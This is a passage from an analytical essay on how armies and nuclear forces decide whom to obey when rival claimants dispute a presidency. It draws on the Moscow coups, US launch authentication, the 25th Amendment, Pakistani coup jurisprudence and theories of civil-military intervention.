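Grachev wanted proof of who was responsible for the order. He could not have doubted that it was genuine, because the president was standing in front of him. Soviet soldiers had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and Vilnius in 1991, and officers believed that politicians had left them to take the blame. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) quotes an officer who said that after 1988 he never received a written order to deploy troops against civilians, "only phone calls", and that Gorbachev later behaved as if he knew nothing about it. According to the same article, the 1991 plotters also refused to put orders to use force in writing. After that coup, Shaposhnikov required two signatures on orders to move troops, his own and the chief of the general staff's, so that it would be clear who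 had issued them.

Demanding a written order also causes delay, which can help either side. Delay helped Yeltsin in 1991 because the crowd around the White House kept growing. On the night of 3 October 1993 it nearly led to his defeat, because armed opponents were on the streets and the police had withdrawn. Grachev may have meant only to protect himself and his men, but his caution helped Rutskoi for several hours.

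The Moscow Times' *My Eyewitness Account of White House Attack* (2013) reports that troops entered the White House shortly before ten that morning under cover of tank and machine-gun fire, and that tanks shelled the upper floors around midday. Grachev said he personally told a tank crew to fire at what he took to be Khasbulatov's window. He insisted that the army fired only six shells, all of them inert, but he also described the blaze that followed. Rutskoi and Khasbulatov surrendered that evening.

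Russian prosecutors counted 147 dead at the White House and the television centre combined, while an earlier official figure was 187. Yeltsin's opponents have claimed many more, some over a thousand. One of Grachev's interviewers put the number of defenders killed at the White House at between 200 and 400. Grachev, who commanded the attack, did not defend the official figure and replied that nobody had counted. These higher figures are hard to check.

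### A norm against taking part in politics

Taylor calls the army's role in 1993 arbitration, not intervention, because rival civilians forced the officers to choose. Taylor attributes their conduct to a professional norm that soldiers should not decide who rules, which Russian officers had learned from their history, beginning with a failed revolt in 1825. In polls between 1992 and 1997, 75 to 90 per cent of officers said that the army should stay out of politics. From 1985 to 1993, fewer than three in a thousand articles in the army's main journal dealt with internal security. In Brazil, by contrast, army journals had begun to focus more on internal threats in the 1950s and 1960s.

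On this account, officers try to stay neutral, and if they cannot, they obey the most legitimate civilian. That fits the army's two weeks of neutrality in 1993. It also fits the aftermath, when the army did not use its victory to seek power even though its budget kept shrinking.

The norm explains 1991 less well, since the defence minister and the commander of ground forces both joined the plot. Taylor replies that officers broke the norm only when the state was collapsing, and even then half-heartedly. This is plausible, but it means the norm is weakest in the crises where it would matter most.

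The bigger difficulty with 1993 is that Taylor describes Yeltsin as the legitimate head of state, when the two sides disputed exactly that and the constitution and the court both favoured Rutskoi. A general who believed in obeying the lawful president could have concluded that Yeltsin had lost the office on 21 September. Officers may have been deferring to the existing chain of command more than judging legitimacy, since Yeltsin had been their commander for nearly two years and his orders came through the usual minister.

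Officers' stated principles were also a poor guide to what they did. In a 1995 survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, cited by the military history site Weapons and Warfare, 51 per cent of officers said they would have disobeyed an order to storm the White House in 1993, but only a handful are known to have disobeyed at the time.

### Expectations about who would win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that the outcome of a coup depends on what officers expect each other to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* summarises his argument that during a coup it is hard to tell which side is winning and very dangerous to join the wrong one. Officers therefore try to join the side they think other officers will join.

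A simple example shows how this can outweigh an officer's own politics. Suppose that being on the losing side costs him 100, and that supporting the side he prefers is worth 10. He prefers the emergency committee but thinks that Yeltsin has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The expected value of each choice is:

Committee: 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50

Yeltsin: −0.4 × 100 = −40

He supports Yeltsin. With these numbers, any officer who prefers the committee will abandon it once he puts Yeltsin's chances above 55 per cent. If many officers reason this way, a rumour that others are changing sides can come true because officers believe it.

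This explains 1991 well. The committee had far more troops, but according to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh argues that this did not matter because Yeltsin's side ran an extensive misinformation campaign. The calls about the Taman division were part of this kind of effort. On 20 August rumours also spread that Yazov had resigned and that airborne commanders had defected, and the committee's spokesmen spent the day denying them.

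The theory explains Yazov's decision to call off the attack less well. By most accounts he was worried about how many civilians his troops would kill, whereas the officers in Singh's theory mainly fear fighting each other. Australian Outlook makes a related criticism, that the theory assumes both factions in an army will put avoiding such a fight above their own interests and beliefs.

The generals' expectations about who would win can explain why they waited in 1993, but not as easily why they finally chose Yeltsin. On the night of 3 October he looked weaker than at any time since the decree. His ally Yegor Gaidar had called supporters onto the streets, partly to convince the army that Yeltsin could win, and parliament's fighters had failed to capture the television centre. This may have been enough to persuade the generals. But the outcome depended mostly on the army itself, so they could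 not simply wait to see who was winning.

### What officers stood to gain

The army's institutional interests are a poor predictor of what it did in either crisis. In 1991 it had a strong reason to save the Soviet Union, and the committee offered the last real chance of doing so, yet commanders would not fight for the committee. In 1993 they fought for a president who had overseen deep cuts to their budget, against a former general whom soldiers generally liked better.

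Personal interest explains the officers' choices somewhat better. Shaposhnikov became defence minister within days of the 1991 coup, and Grachev, after helping both sides, got the same job the following year. By 1993 Grachev had filled the other senior commands with friends, and Rutskoi had already named a replacement for him, so Grachev had strong reasons to want Yeltsin to win. But this makes his hesitation on 3 October odd, since delay put his own post at risk. He may have been more afraid of a split in the army, or of being blamed for a massacre, than of losing his job. Ambition also does not explain why Major Yevdokimov took a large risk in 1991 for a side that had almost no troops.

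The norm probably explains best why the generals held back in both years, while fear of blame explains why they wanted someone else to take responsibility for the decision. The law of succession predicts very little, because the army abandoned the regular chain of command in 1991 and supported the side that had lost in court in 1993. The clearest difference between the two years is that Yeltsin went to the generals himself in 1993 and told them to attack, whereas Yazov never gave that order in 1991, though he had a plan ready and hundreds of tanks in the city.

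## Nuclear command when it is unclear who is president

In October 1993, Yeltsin could give his generals orders in person. A missile crew never sees the president and may have only minutes to act, so nuclear forces rely on codes. Their command system comes closer than any other existing one to the obedience of a machine. Crews quickly check that an order is authentic and leave others to decide who is entitled to give one.

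### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when the rightful commander orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Measures that serve one goal tend to harm the other. A lock that stops a rogue colonel will also stop a loyal one if an attack destroys the capital before anyone can send him the code. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower dealt with that danger by secretly authorising some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach Washington, which meant trusting them not to misjudge the situation. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force cared so much about "always" that it kept the locks on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this.

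In the United States, only the president has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) traces this authority to August 1945, when President Harry Truman learned that the military planned to use a third atomic bomb on 19 August and told its leaders not to do so without his explicit approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, a president today doesn't need anyone's agreement to order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

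After a warning of attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other officers, who would describe the attack and the options. An aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly contains a book of war plans. The president picks a plan and proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". IFLScience's *Nuclear Football* explains that an officer in the Pentagon's war room reads out a challenge, such as "Papa-Tango", and the president must give the matching reply. The war room then sends the crews an encoded order with further codes, which they check against sealed ones.

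Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts therefore think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

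A correct reply to the challenge shows that the person on the line has the president's card, but not that he is sane, free from coercion or still in office. It is not even firm proof of identity, since cards get lost. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs under Bill Clinton, wrote in his memoir that the White House lost track of the president's codes for months in about 2000. The crews know even less, because matching codes show only that the order came through the proper channel. They depend on someone higher in the chain of command having checked who gave it.

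Officers may refuse an unlawful order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has written that officers must follow orders that are legal and "have come from competent authority". The Congressional Research Service expects legal objections to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. But the objections it means concern the attack itself, such as whether it would kill too many civilians. The published procedure has no step for checking whether the person with the card is still the competent authority.

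### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, noticed part of this gap in 1973. He was training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California while the Watergate scandal threatened Richard Nixon's presidency. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* reports that he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that the system contained checks to stop one man from starting a nuclear war on a whim. In an interview with Radiolab (2017) more than forty years later, he recalled the instructors saying that each launch officer controlled more firepower than all the generals in history.

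Accounts differ slightly on what he asked. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) stresses whether the order was lawful, while the history blog Nuclear Secrecy summarizes his question as whether the order was legal, considered and sane. Legality and sanity are separate issues, because an order from a disturbed president can still be lawful, and a sane president might give an order an hour after his term has ended. An underground crew would receive the same kind of message in each case.

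The Air Force took Hering off the course. It argued that a launch officer did not need to know how the president's orders were checked. He replied that he did, because he would be the one turning the key. After a board found that he had failed to show acceptable qualities of leadership, the Air Force forced him out, and he became a long-distance truck driver.

The Air Force had a reasonable case against letting crews decide. Crews have almost no information about the president's state of mind, and if each had to guess, an enemy might hope that enough would guess wrong. But Hering was asking whether anyone had the job of making that judgement, rather than asking to make it himself, and nobody did.

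### Officials who tried to add a check, 1974 and 2021

At least two senior officials have reportedly tried to place an informal check on a president's nuclear orders. In August 1974, during Nixon's last days in office, people around him worried about his drinking and his mood. Coffee or Die, a military news and culture site, repeats the common account that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had commanders check with one of them before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. The story rests mostly on what Schlesinger told people afterwards, and no written instruction has surfaced.

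The same site says the football stayed behind when Nixon left the White House by helicopter on 9 August. He left at about ten in the morning, but his resignation did not reach Kissinger until 11:35. If the account is right, the only person with legal authority to order a launch spent about an hour and a half in the air without the football.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had a similar worry after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that he assured the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, that procedures would prevent an illegal or unjustified launch. He also told the officers who staff the Pentagon's command centre to involve him in any order for military action, nuclear or not.

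Whether he had the authority to do this depends on what he meant by being involved. By law the chairman is the president's main military adviser but is not in the chain of command, which runs from the president through the defence secretary to the commanders. Milley told Congress in a memorandum that September that he belonged to the "chain of communication", and that in a nuclear crisis he would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. Reminding duty officers to call him was consistent with that role, but promising to prevent a launch was not. Dehn, in *The Good Officer*, finds that the assurances reported in *Peril* went well beyond Milley's statutory powers.

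Milley's critics and defenders disagreed less about the law than about what a general should do when the law offers no help. Alexander Vindman, a retired officer who had reported Trump's pressure on Ukraine in 2019, said that Milley should have resigned instead of undermining the chain of command. Tom Nichols of the Naval War College agreed that Milley had overstepped, but thought the country should be glad he did. Dehn defends measured resistance, arguing that Congress and the courts are too slow to stop an irreparable act, so any effective check has to come from inside the executive branch. He also argues that an order can be within the president's powers and still be "constitutionally corrupt" if the president means it to undermine the constitution. General Lott could have used similar arguments to defend his march on Rio in 1955. Richard Correll, a later nominee to lead Strategic Command,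 told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers that he knew of no law that lets the military operate outside the chain of command.

Nixon and Trump were both undoubtedly president during these events. But if either had sent an authenticated launch order, the officers on duty would have had a valid order from the president and a conflicting instruction to wait for someone else. Schlesinger and Milley wanted to make a catastrophe less likely, and may well have done so. They also created the potential for a small dispute over authority, in which the most junior people present would have had to decide whom to obey.

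### The afternoon Reagan was shot

On 30 March 1981 a gunman wounded President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel, and surgeons operated on him for much of the afternoon. Hospital staff had cut off his clothes, and FBI agents collecting evidence took his nuclear code card. Vice-President George Bush was on a plane from Texas without a secure voice link to the White House.

Richard Allen, the national security adviser, taped the discussion in the White House Situation Room and later published parts of it. Officials reassured one another that one football was near Bush and that a duplicate was in the room. Secretary of State Alexander Haig went upstairs and told reporters that he was in control at the White House until the vice-president returned. He put himself third in line, though the law places the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate ahead of him. He also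 said that no alert measures were necessary, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had just raised the readiness of some bomber crews. The two men argued about it when Haig came back.

Reagan was still legally president while he was unconscious, but he could not give an order and did not have his authentication card. Bush reportedly had the means to identify himself to the Pentagon, but none of the president's powers had legally passed to him. The White House counsel had drafted papers to transfer them, but another aide locked the papers in a safe because he thought the discussion premature. If a warning had come in that afternoon, the war room would probably have taken Bush's orders anyway.

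### A contested incapacity under the 25th Amendment

Those papers would have invoked the 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967. A president who expects to be unconscious can hand over power temporarily by writing to the leaders of both houses of Congress, and several have done so before medical procedures. Section 4, which has never been used, covers a president who cannot or will not step aside.

| Step | Time limit | Who holds the president's powers |
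|---|---|---|
| The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to serve | None | Vice-president, immediately |
| The president declares in writing that he is able | None | Vice-president, on the usual reading |
| The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet repeat their declaration | 4 days; if they do not, the president resumes his powers | Vice-president |
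| Congress assembles, if it is not in session | 48 hours | Vice-president |
| Congress votes | 21 days | Vice-president, who keeps them only if two thirds of each house agree |

The vice-president, as acting president, would command the armed forces for up to 25 days after the president objected, or 27 if Congress had to be recalled. If two thirds of each house did not vote in time that the president was unable to serve, the president would take command again.

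The amendment is weakest in the four days after the president objects. It provides that he "shall resume the powers and duties of his office unless" those who declared him unable to serve repeat their declaration within four days. A president could read that as returning him to power at once. Its drafters in Congress explained that the vice-president would stay in charge during the wait, and most scholars accept this, but an officer reading only the text might not.

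The first step could also be disputed. A cabinet majority is eight of the 15 heads of executive departments. If eight sign and the president says he dismissed one of them an hour earlier, the vice-president would claim command under the amendment and the president would claim that the declaration was void. The president's card would still work until somebody cancelled it. Lawyers also disagree about whether an acting secretary counts. That question mattered in January 2021, when two cabinet members resigned after the Capitol attack and the House of Representatives urged Vice-President Mike Pence to use Section 4, which he refused to do.

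### Weapons in the wrong hands, 1961 and 1991

Whoever physically holds a nuclear weapon may be able to ignore who is lawfully president. France nearly faced this problem in April 1961, when retired generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggane, more than a thousand kilometres south in the Sahara, French scientists had a nuclear device almost ready to test. Challe reportedly asked the general in charge of the test to keep the device for the rebels. The team exploded it on 25 April instead, with a yield well below the intended level, and the putsch collapsed within a day.

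Later accounts differ on whether de Gaulle's government hurried the test to keep the device from Challe. The government had already planned a test for that spring, and there is little sign that the rebels had a plan for a bomb. Even so, no code protected the device, and control of it depended on which general the guards at Reggane obeyed.

The Soviet system had more safeguards, but the defence minister, who helped run it, joined the coup of August 1991. Three officials had nuclear briefcases: President Gorbachev, Marshal Yazov as defence minister, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the general staff. The plotters cut Gorbachev's communications in Crimea on 18 August, which also cut off the officers who looked after his briefcase. Those officers took it back to Moscow the next day. For about two days, Yazov's ministry had all three briefcases.

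Requiring more than one briefcase would have guarded against a single rogue official only if he could not take the others. Blair believed that the general staff could have launched without Gorbachev in any case, because it had all the codes it needed. The commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy reportedly agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. If so, the final safeguard was a private agreement among three officers who, under the formal rules, should have obeyed any order with the right codes.

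### Noon on 20 January 2021

The outgoing president normally hands over the nuclear football at the inauguration, with the incoming president present. Donald Trump skipped Joe Biden's inauguration and flew to Florida that morning with an aide carrying one football, while a second aide waited near Biden at the Capitol with another. Biden took the oath about ten minutes early, but under the Constitution Trump remained president until noon. At noon Trump's codes stopped working and Biden's became valid, although the two men were more than a thousand kilometres apart.

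This is the best evidence that a credential can pass to a new president without the outgoing president's help. It worked because the officials who issue and cancel the codes had a fixed time to act and one certified successor. If two people had taken the oath that day, each with an arguable claim, those officials would have had to decide whose card to activate. If they had activated neither, the country would have been unable to order a retaliatory strike, and if they had activated both, crews could have received two authentic but incompatible orders. This is an inference from how the codes work, since no nuclear state has had two certified presidents at once.

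Most proposals for reform address the danger of a reckless president rather than uncertainty about who is president. In polling cited by the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over a launch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that older reforms were meant to prevent accidents and launches by rogue commanders, whereas current ones are meant to stop a president from unwisely striking first. One bill before Congress, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, would require a declaration of war before a first strike. That would constrain a reckless president, but crews would still need to know whose order to retaliate was valid.

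### Official policy on AI and nuclear launch

The United States has committed to keeping nuclear decisions in human hands. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed this in November 2024, and the following month Congress added it to the annual defence act (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. It also protects the "validation of communications from command authorities", which covers checking codes. It states a policy but sets no tests or penalties. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026 in its report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

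A month later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove humans from steps critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it promises a classified annex, which may cover them. Section 1638 remains in force because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

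In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted for a stricter rule. Its draft defence bill would categorically ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee's draft would not do so.

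AI can influence a launch decision without making it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software meant to filter out false missile tracks and proposals to compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles. Such tools could prevent a false alarm, but they could also produce a confident assessment that leaves out the political context, and a president with less than ten minutes to decide would have little chance to question it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) treats human launch authority as a broad political principle that governments have yet to turn into working safeguards.

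All of these commitments concern whether a human decides, and they assume everyone knows which human. Suppose software checked the codes and a person still had to turn the key. The force could fully meet the requirement for human action, but whoever maintained the software's list of valid codes would have determined which claimant's orders reached that person.

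## Whether choosing whom to obey is itself intervention

Whoever maintains a list of valid launch codes helps to decide which of two presidents can give an order, even if they only want the list to be accurate. Officers in several of the earlier crises were in a similar position. They said they were staying out of politics because they followed the country's institutions or kept their troops in barracks, but what they did still helped one side. If a force cannot avoid this, it makes little sense to tell it to stay out. The reasoning runs as follows:

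1. Two claimants, each with an arguable title, give a force incompatible orders.
2. Whether the force obeys one, the other or neither changes who is likely to prevail.
3. Conduct that foreseeably affects who governs is political intervention.
4. So every response open to the force is intervention.

Maurer reaches a similar conclusion about a general who serves an undisputed president but thinks the president's order violates the Constitution. Any "action or inaction" by the general will look like either defiance of the president or desertion of the Constitution. Maurer also quotes the political scientist Risa Brooks, who calls a military leader's silence "an ineluctably political act".

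### Whether the law already has an answer

One objection is that at most one of the claimants can be president. If the law determines which one, an officer who obeys that person is doing a soldier's ordinary job, and the rival's "arguable title" is a mistake.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of the idea that legal questions nearly always have right answers. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is deeply divided over whether that makes it sacrilegious. Dworkin argued that this disagreement does not show, as many lawyers would say, that there is no right answer and the judge is free to choose. People also disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, even though there is a fact about whether he did.

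Dworkin's argument depends on what he called dispositive concepts, such as a valid contract. Judges have a duty to enforce a contract if it is valid and a duty not to if it is not. Lawyers talk as if there were no third possibility. "President" seems to work the same way for a soldier. When the written rules did not settle a case, Dworkin looked for the answer in the principles that best justify a country's legal practice as a whole, a view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism*. He accepted that some cases might have no right answer, but thought they were very rare in a mature legal system.

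Dworkin was arguing against H.L.A. Hart, who thought that law, including its foundational rules, is uncertain in borderline cases. "The Foundations of a Legal System" (Hart, 1961) explains that officials identify the law by a "rule of recognition". In Britain, for example, a council's by-law is valid because a minister's order allows it, the order is valid because a statute allows it, and the statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. No further law makes Parliament's enactments valid. The rule that they count as law exists because judges and other officials use it.

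Officials can therefore disagree about the rule itself. In the early 1950s South Africa's parliament passed measures that the courts declared invalid. Parliament then created a special court, which overruled the judges, and the ordinary courts declared that court invalid too. Hart thought that if the government had not backed down, the country would have faced an "endless oscillation" between two views of what counted as law. A South African officer could not have settled the dispute by reading the constitution more carefully, because the two sides interpreted the same text differently.

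Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, says that at this level a question may arise "to which there is no answer—only answers". A court may settle it, but may gain the authority to do so only afterwards, when people go along with the ruling. As Hart puts it, "Here all that succeeds is success." He was writing about judges, who can draw on the prestige of their ordinary, rule-governed work, and he warned that some issues divide a society too deeply for a court to settle. Generals have no such record of deciding legal questions. An army that installs a president may succeed in the same way, but its success would not show that the law had favoured that president beforehand.

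Legal philosophers still argue about whether every legal dispute has a right answer. Moss's *In Defence of the Concept of Law* defends the foundations of Hart's theory against some of its most serious critics. A post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024) sketches a defence of the view that some cases have no right answer, using John Finnis's distinction between obligations within a legal system and the moral obligation to obey the law. An officer with an hour to decide could not work out whether a particular dispute has a right answer. The question matters when others later judge the officer, who cannot have got the law wrong if it had no answer.

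Dworkin may well be right about most disputed presidencies. Côte d'Ivoire's electoral law, for example, gave a fairly clear answer in 2010. But the argument assumes only that each side's claim is arguable, and a bad claim can look arguable to a soldier. In *(Un)Lawful Orders*, Ghiotto imagines an American president who loses an election, loses every court challenge, still claims to be president and invokes the Insurrection Act against the winner. Ghiotto argues that government lawyers could give the resulting orders a "gloss of lawfulness" that officers lack the training to see through. American military law also presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who wrongly refuses one risks prison.

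The argument that choosing whom to obey is itself intervention would still apply if everybody knew the right choice. An officer who obeys the rightful president makes that president more likely to keep power, even when the law justifies doing so.

### Kelsen in Pakistan's courts

Judges face a version of the officer's problem after a coup, when they must decide whether the new rulers' decrees are law. Some have relied on the Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who held that every legal order rests on a "basic norm", roughly an assumption that people ought to obey the constitution or whoever first laid it down. If revolutionaries overthrow a monarchy and people generally obey the new order, lawyers start to assume a new basic norm, and the revolutionaries' decrees count as law. If the revolution fails, the same acts are treason. Rasool (2019), in *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistan's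 Application of Kelsen's Grundnorm*, points out that Kelsen separated law from morality, so his theory provides no basis for judging how a new order comes to power.

On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza annulled Pakistan's constitution and put the army chief, General Ayub Khan, in charge of martial law. The Supreme Court was about to hear the state's appeal in the case of two men whom a council of elders had convicted of murder. A lower court had ruled for the men, finding that such trials violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. The hearing began on the sixth day after the coup, according to Frontline, an Indian magazine. In *Pakistan v Dosso* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a successful revolution is a "law-creating fact" and that courts must test new laws against the new order, not the annulled constitution, so the convictions stood. Within about a day of the judgment,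 Ayub removed Mirza and sent him into exile.

Ayub's coup was as lawful as Mirza's by the court's reasoning, as long as it succeeded. The judges also ruled only twenty days after Mirza's coup, far too soon to tell whether a revolution had succeeded. Hart held that events "in short spaces of time" cannot show whether a legal system has ceased to exist. The judges also helped the revolution succeed by declaring it successful, much as soldiers do when they obey a new ruler.

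Raza's *On the Disruption of Post-colonial Constitutional Order* says the court turned to Kelsen because it had no precedent to follow, and that courts in several other post-colonial states used the same theory over the next five decades. Rhodesia, whose white-minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965, was an important exception. In 1968 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for many British territories, refused to treat that government as lawful. It did not object to the result in *Dosso*, but said the position was very different when two rivals were still contending for power, as they were in Rhodesia, where Britain was still trying to regain control. Kelsen's principle offers little help until one side has won.

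Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in April 1972, in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab*, a challenge to a detention under martial law. Ayub had resigned in 1969 and asked the army chief, General Yahya Khan, to take over, although the constitution passed the presidency to the speaker of the National Assembly. The court held that Yahya had been a usurper and that judges did not have to apply Kelsen's theory. Dworkin's view holds up well here, because the law in 1969 was clear about who should take over and the army ignored it.

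But the court gave that answer three years late, after Yahya had lost a war and left office. After General Zia ul-Haq's coup in 1977, the same court upheld his rule on a different ground, state necessity. It did much the same for General Pervez Musharraf in 2000. In 2009 it declared Musharraf's later emergency rule unconstitutional, but by then he too was out of power. An officer who relied on the courts to identify a usurper might not have had a ruling until after the usurper left power.

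Effective control is an even worse guide for an army than for a court, because an officer who asks which claimant controls the country is partly asking whom the army will obey. If every officer waits to see who has control, nobody has it, and if they all obey the same claimant, their obedience gives him control.

### Whether a force can avoid changing the outcome

Suppose claimant A has a 90 per cent chance of governing if the force obeys A, 20 per cent if it obeys claimant B, and 60 per cent if it stays in barracks and obeys neither. Staying in barracks still affects the outcome, because it leaves A's chance 30 points lower than obeying A would and 40 points higher than obeying B would. The force would have no influence only if all three figures were the same, and it cannot make them the same by choosing carefully.

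Sometimes an army's choice barely affects who ends up governing. When the Gambian army declined to fight for Jammeh in 2017, the West African force at the border was probably strong enough to install Barrow anyway. General Badjie's decision mattered more for how many people would die than for who would govern. A single soldier in a large army usually has even less influence. But officers watch each other, and a few tanks that appear to change sides can persuade a garrison that one side is winning, as Yeltsin's staff understood in 1991. A small unit therefore can't be sure that its choice won't matter.

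Another objection is that a force may have no choice left to make. If a published rule already determines whose orders count, both factions know it and can plan accordingly, and in a crisis the force does what everybody expected. Accusing it of intervening seems as odd as accusing a bank of taking sides in a family quarrel because it honours the signature on the account.

Whoever wrote the rule has still made a choice, though. If Côte d'Ivoire's army had obeyed the president whom the Constitutional Council named, the result would have depended on those who gave the Council the last word and those who appointed its members, including Gbagbo himself. Rule-writers can also predict what kinds of people a rule will favour, even if they cannot know who those people will be. A rule that keeps troops under their existing commander until a court orders otherwise will tend to help incumbents, and a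 stand-down rule will tend to help whichever side is stronger without the army.

It is still better to make the choice early. People who write a rule years before a dispute are less likely to know which side they will be on when it applies, and opponents have time to object, amend the rule or challenge it in court. These safeguards are missing when a general decides in the middle of the night. But an early rule settles less than it seems to if the claimants disagree about whether its conditions have been met.

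### Aims and effects

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that any conduct which foreseeably affects who governs is intervention. An election official who certifies a result affects who governs, and so does a judge who orders a recount. A football referee who awards a late penalty may decide the match without playing for either team. Calling all of these people interveners makes the word too broad to identify what is wrong with a coup.

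"Intervention" has a wider and a narrower sense. In the wider sense, a force intervenes whenever its conduct foreseeably affects who governs. In the narrower sense, it intervenes only when its own view of who should govern, or who is entitled to, determines what it does. The argument shows only that a force with real influence can't avoid intervening in the wider sense. People who tell an army to stay out of politics usually mean the narrower one.

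Confusing the two senses can make a coup sound reasonable. A general might argue that since the army will affect the outcome whatever it does, it may as well choose the best one. But unavoidable influence does not give anyone permission to use it as they like. A referee also cannot avoid affecting the match, which is a good reason to follow the rules.

The first norm in Maurer's list of those that most American scholars and officers accept is that the military should not dictate policy "through action or inaction". In the wider sense of intervention, a general faced with two rival presidents could hardly comply, since even doing nothing would help to settle whose policies prevail. The norm therefore makes sense only if it concerns the general's reasons for acting or not acting.

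But good intentions are not a complete excuse. A long tradition in ethics treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen, but still holds people responsible for some foreseen harm. A general who keeps his troops in barracks, knowing that one claimant's militia is about to massacre the other's supporters, cannot defend himself by saying that he only wanted to be neutral. If he could have protected those people without putting anyone in power, he should have.

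Intentions are also hard to judge from outside, and officers have good reason to misreport them. One way to avoid relying on them is to ask whether the force would have done the same if the claimants had changed places. General Prayut, who pressed only Thailand's elected government to give way in 2014, does badly on this test. The American Joint Chiefs do better, because their reasons for naming Joe Biden as the next commander in January 2021 would have applied to Donald Trump if he had won.

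### What officers owe when civilian authorities disagree

The classic advice to American officers comes from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which argued that officers should be "politically sterile and neutral" and that civilians should in return let them run their own profession. In a passage Maurer quotes, Huntington discusses an order that seems illegal to an officer but not to the politician who gave it. He says that judges exist to decide such questions, and that the officer must in any event give "a considerable presumption of validity to the opinion of the statesman". When two statesmen each claim to be president, the presumption supports both, so the officer can only turn to the judges, who may not rule in time or may, as in Côte d'Ivoire, be part of the dispute.

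The political scientist Peter Feaver argues that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". If a president chooses a foolish war, the generals should give their advice and then obey. But this right comes with the office, so someone who wrongly claims to be president is not entitled to obedience.

Maurer more usefully compares a general to a lawyer who works for an organisation. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, such a lawyer represents the organisation itself, which acts through its "duly authorized constituents". A general likewise owes loyalty to the presidency, not to the person who holds it. If two boards of directors claimed to run a company, its lawyer should serve neither board's private interests. The lawyer would still need to know which board was duly authorised, but could ask a court or resign. An army can't resign, and withdrawing may help one of the claimants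 win.

Maurer mainly proposes a law to protect senior officers who defy a president in extreme cases. Maurer borrows a two-part test from Dehn, whose work on General Milley discussed similar problems. First, the officer must reasonably believe, "to a moral certainty", that the order is manifestly unconstitutional or would seriously damage the most important constitutional principles. Second, the officer may take only steps that are necessary, do less constitutional harm than the order would, and are likely to stop it long enough for others to act. Maurer objects that the test does not tell an officer what to do when two of the most important principles conflict.

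A disputed presidency can bring civilian control into conflict with respect for elections, because the two may favour different people. The effect of an order is a more helpful test, since an order to guard a power station is harmless whoever gives it. An officer who doesn't know who is president can refuse to arrest either claimant or clear either one's supporters off the streets, while continuing to protect hospitals and water supplies. This gives courts or legislators time to act. Delay is not neutral in effect, since it helped Yeltsin in 1991 and nearly ruined him in 1993, but it avoids actions that nobody could later undo.

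### Four grades of intervention

If a force with real influence always intervenes in the wider sense, what matters is how it does so. The table ranks four kinds of conduct by how much the force's own judgement determines the outcome. The examples fit these categories only approximately, because officers often had several motives.

| Grade | What decides the force's conduct | A case that comes close |
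|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable influence | Ordinary duties under an undisputed commander | Federal troops who kept the peace during the disputed count of 1876 |
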